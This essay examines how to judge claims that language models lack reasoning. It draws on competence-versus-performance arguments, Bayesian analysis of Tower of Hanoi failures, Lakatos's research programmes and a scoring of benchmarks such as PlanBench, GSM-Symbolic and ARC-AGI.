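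PlanBench set a clear standard for success by counting any valid plan as correct. Apple's puzzle paper found that models lacked "generalizable reasoning" but did not specify how reliably a system must solve larger puzzles to have it.

A definition can also be clear without predicting behavior. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, discusses an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. He accepts the argument if meaning is defined as the relation between language and the outside world. On that definition, a translation program that had built a detailed model of the world from text alone would still lack meaning, however well it translated. Other researchers nevertheless cited the argument as if it explained the weak performance of particular models. One paper used it to motivate a new training technique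 for models that still learned only from text, so the technique could not have supplied meaning in this sense.

The timing of a definition also matters. Kambhampati's group classed o1 as a new kind of system after seeing its scores, so the classification could not be tested by those scores.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to judge the minds of infants and animals, which cannot explain themselves. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) recommends borrowing their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

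Babies expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys. When researchers showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. They probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak. Their vocal tract might be the obstacle, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since Nim failed even after the researchers had removed the most likely alternative explanation, Firestone thinks one can more safely conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

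*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, Lawsen argued that the models had the method but did not write out long answers, an obstacle much like the vocal tract. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed that obstacle by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed. Pushkin and Abbé removed other obstacles by supplying a direct rule and isolating each step, and their models then solved far larger Checker Jumping puzzles than the models Apple tested had.

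An excuse for a model's failure is useful if the defender names a constraint that an experimenter can remove. A defender who says "the model could do it with the right prompt" names none, and can repeat the excuse after every failure. Optimists can use it to dismiss contrary evidence, just as critics can use an unlimited notion of approximate retrieval.

Researchers can also test the claim that more training of the same kind will not help. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with elephant-like skin as an elephant because they rely on texture. When researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the object, the networks began to rely on shape. They had already been able to learn this, but their earlier training had not required it. The same may be true of language models that use every number in a school math problem, even irrelevant ones.

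Firestone also describes a failure that such explanations do not account for. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and limited human eyesight could only have made the task harder for people. This is good evidence that networks of that type, at least, lacked something.

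### What a failure can show

A predicted failure is evidence of a missing ingredient only to the extent that a system with the ingredient would be less likely to fail. Suppose that a system without reasoning would fail the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, 95% of the time. A system that reasons but slips on 1% of its moves would also fail about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^255 ≈ 0.92. Bayes' rule says how much one failure should change someone's mind:

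odds after = odds before × (0.95 / 0.92) ≈ odds before × 1.03.

Someone who began 50% confident that the system does not reason should now be 50.8% confident. Even 25 failures in 25 attempts would raise that only to about two in three. A success would be little better as evidence, because a system that reasons is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed as one that does not. Even if both success rates were known exactly, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than 400 attempts on average.

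A better test would use the same puzzle but ask for a single move. Eight disks can be arranged on three pegs in 3^8 = 6,561 legal ways, and the usual solution passes through only 256 of them. The tester picks 100 positions at random and asks for the next move on the shortest route to the goal. Someone who has memorized the usual solution can look up about 4% of the answers. Almost every position allows three legal moves, and exactly one is on the shortest route, so a system that guesses among legal moves would be right about a third of the time.

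A system that reasons can find the move with one decision per disk, starting from the largest. If a disk is already on its target peg, the next smaller disk has the same target. If it is not, all the smaller disks must first be on the third peg, which becomes their target. The move is to put the smallest misplaced disk on its target. If the system has a 1% chance of error in each of eight decisions, it is right 0.99^8 ≈ 92% of the time.

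| Test | Without reasoning | Reasoning, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Full eight-disk solution | fails 95% of attempts | fails 92% of attempts |
| Next move from 100 random positions | about 36 right | about 92 right |

Chance would rarely move either score by more than 15 points, so a single run of 100 questions is enough to tell the two systems apart. A score of 65 would fit neither system and would suggest that the model has some partial method. A critic who believes that a model has better patterns than the guesser in this example has to say what score those patterns would produce, and why it would be lower than 92.

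This test measures whether a model can choose a move by rule. It would miss a model that can do so but whose method breaks down in a long solution. To test for that failure, the tester should compare error rates per move at several puzzle sizes, since the rate rises with puzzle size only if the method breaks down.

### Solvable questions, room to answer, and enough attempts

Apple's experiment included some puzzles that had no solution and others whose solutions were too long to write out. Failing either kind doesn't show that a model lacks an ingredient needed for reasoning. Before scoring, the tester should run a solver on every question and measure the length of a correct answer in the required format. The tester should also count wrong answers separately from unfinished ones, since they have different causes.

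A test's answer format can produce strange answers. Some image-recognition networks confidently labeled meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a short list of the same kind of labels, people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

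A test can also mislead if it consists of questions that some model has already failed. Bowman points out that any model that makes errors will score zero on a test built from them, and that similar models will also do badly whatever their ability. One could build a test in the same way on which a careful person scores zero, because reasonable people disagree about some questions. Such tests help developers find weaknesses, but their scores don't measure how often a model fails in general. Single examples that critics pick because a well-known model got them wrong don't measure this either.

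Both the number of attempts and the definition of an attempt matter. Because the GSM-Symbolic questions share 100 templates, Długosz and colleagues randomly resampled the templates instead of individual answers. Psychologists who study language had encountered this problem by 1973, when Herbert Clark warned against drawing conclusions about language in general from the particular words in an experiment. Długosz and colleagues' first, simpler method found significant changes in ten models, compared with eight in the final count, so the count depends partly on the method.

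Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If 20 models had no real weakness and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests.

### People under the same conditions

Critics often compare models with an imagined person who never makes mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability. It adds that AI researchers have thought hard about evaluating machines skeptically, but have seldom been as skeptical about the humans they compare them with. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about algorithms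 depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task.

No one has tested people under the conditions of Apple's experiment. A fair test would give adults the written rules, no disks to move, and one chance to write 255 moves without an error. If most of them failed, a model's failure could not show that it lacks something people have, but if many succeeded by working slowly, Apple's result would count against models more than it seems to now.

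Firestone notes that a fair comparison can require different conditions. Psychologists who study how animals respond to reward, for example, give rats water and human adults money, because money doesn't motivate rats. In the ConceptARC experiment, people saw colored grids, while the models did best with digits. Giving people digits would make the inputs identical but could put them at a disadvantage. A test of whether models lack an ability should give each solver the format that suits it best, while a test of whether a model can replace a person in some job should put both under the conditions of that job.

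### Newer models

A failure on a test is evidence only about the model tested. Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for describing current systems as less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered a reading test in a way that fooled the best systems but not people. On one version of the altered test, the best system in the study scored 39 out of 100, and a 2019 model scored 69. Yet in 2020 Tal Linzen cited the 2017 study to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

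Bowman also looked at ten papers that analyzed language models, all from one 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with much the same design reached 96%. Anyone who read that literature as a whole would have compared the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones.

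He proposed that researchers who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. He did not ask the same of reported successes, because developers try to repeat those with each new model, while hardly anyone retests failures.

Some critics in this debate did repeat their tests, as Kambhampati's group and McCoy and colleagues did with o1-preview.

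Bowman worried about a practical consequence. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. He also opposed hype, which he called real and harmful. McDermott's warning applies to hype, since a developer who names a program's output "thinking" has assumed what he ought to demonstrate. A fair report of a test has to heed both warnings, for instance by stating GPT-4's score on the renamed planning problems without adding "cannot reason" or "is starting to reason".

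### Deciding when to give up the claim

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that intellectual honesty meant stating in advance which result would make one abandon a position. His colleague Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought this too simple. Suppose a radio telescope appears to detect planets where a theory of gravity rules them out. An astronomer could reject either that theory or the theory of radio waves on which the telescope depends. The observation conflicts with the two theories taken together, so it doesn't show which one is wrong.

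Tests of language models depend on assumptions. A score of zero on River Crossing can mean that the model does not reason or that the puzzle has no solution. Critics can therefore reasonably question a surprising success, for example by asking whether the answers had leaked, and developers can reasonably question a surprising failure.

A claim could survive forever if everyone may question everything. To prevent this, Lakatos proposed judging a series of revisions instead of a single theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he distinguished a hard core, which scientists protect, from auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

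A series of revisions is progressive if each new version predicts something that its rivals do not, and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A series is degenerating if it only explains failures after the event. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which had predicted that workers would grow ever poorer. When living standards rose instead, its defenders explained this with a theory of imperialism.

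By this standard, the critics' revisions differ, even within one group. McCoy and colleagues took a progressive step when they correctly predicted that o1-preview would still do worse on improbable answers. When Kambhampati's group reclassified o1, it protected the older claim about language models and predicted nothing new. The group's later claim that traces need not mean anything did have a surprising consequence, and the experiment with traces from the wrong mazes confirmed it, though only in small networks.

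Optimists also revise their claims. "The next model will do it" is a prediction if it comes with a date and a score, but without them it is a way to keep the original claim from being proved wrong.

A critic doesn't have to drop a claim after one contrary result, but should be able to say roughly what evidence would be enough to drop it. For the claim that a model cannot choose moves by rule, that evidence could be a score above 80 on 100 random Tower of Hanoi positions, without tools and with new names for the disks and pegs, repeated on a second puzzle with an equally simple rule. If a model passes, the critic could still argue that it loses track during long solutions, but that would be a different claim and would need its own test.

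### The main tests scored

The ratings below are judgments, and a defender of any of these tests could argue for a better rating. In the column on giving up the claim, "Partly" means that the researchers' prediction implied which result would count against their claim, but they gave no number.

| Test | Defined beforehand | Failure tells explanations apart | Solvable, with room to answer | Enough samples | People tested alike | Result for giving up the claim | Run on newer models |
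|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, renamed problems (2022) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ciphers and word lists, McCoy and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| GSM-Symbolic, with irrelevant clauses (2024) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| GSM1k (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Apple's puzzles (2025) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
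| ConceptARC with reasoning models (2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| ARC-AGI (2019–2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

GSM1k and the cipher tests are among the best rated, but they addressed narrow questions, and neither could settle whether models reason. The two Apple papers drew the broadest conclusions and have the weakest ratings. Chollet's tests are the exception, since his question was as broad as Apple's but he had said in advance what result would answer it.

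Most of the missing entries would have been easy to fill. A panel of people could have answered the kiwi questions in an afternoon, and critics could easily have written down what result would change their minds.

### Forecasts that wait for a last missing piece

Some forecasts of AI progress use the missing-ingredient claim in reverse, predicting that progress will jump once the last ingredient arrives because systems already have most of what general intelligence needs. The arithmetic is sound. If a task needs four independent abilities, and a system applies three of them correctly 95% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time, it completes the task 0.95³ × 0.10 ≈ 9% of the time. Raising the fourth ability to 95% raises the success rate to 81%.

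But the success rate jumps only if the fourth ability arrives suddenly. If that ability improves from 10% to 50% over a few years and then to 95%, the success rate passes through 43% on the way, and observers see steady progress. Forecasting a jump therefore requires a reason to expect the fourth ability to arrive all at once.

The forecaster also has to name the missing ingredient in advance. When o1-preview did far better than ordinary language models on the renamed planning problems, it seemed to have gained something they lacked. Some would say this was a long chain of thought trained by reinforcement learning. Chollet guessed at the time of o3 that it was a search through many possible chains, and Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it was just more specific training. None of them had named his explanation beforehand as the last missing ingredient, so the jump does not confirm any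 of the explanations. Anyone can name a missing ingredient after each jump, so an argument that does this fits every possible history of AI.

It is also hard to tell when the missing ingredient has arrived. A jump in scores can't be the sign, because if the forecaster says the ingredient has arrived whenever scores jump, the forecast cannot fail. An independent sign can be hard to find. For Marcus, the missing ingredient is symbol manipulation, and Astra's notes during ARC's games look like symbols to him, but nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a model manipulating symbols.

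Researchers can partly test such a forecast by supplying the missing ingredient from outside, before models gain it themselves. When Apple's team gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the scores hardly changed. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a procedure for catching errors, which let models solve much larger puzzles. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves also sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. Each experiment covered one kind of task, and a forecast about general intelligence would need the same result on many.

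Bowman wanted researchers to foresee major progress well in advance, and he thought better forecasting methods would help. He noted in 2021 that the best available method, extrapolating from the size of models and their training data, mostly predicted how well a model would guess the next word and was much less informative about what it would be able to do. A forecaster who expects a jump could fill this gap by naming the ability, the test that will detect it, and the other scores that should rise within a year of its arrival. If the ability appears and those scores don't rise, it was not the last missing ingredient.
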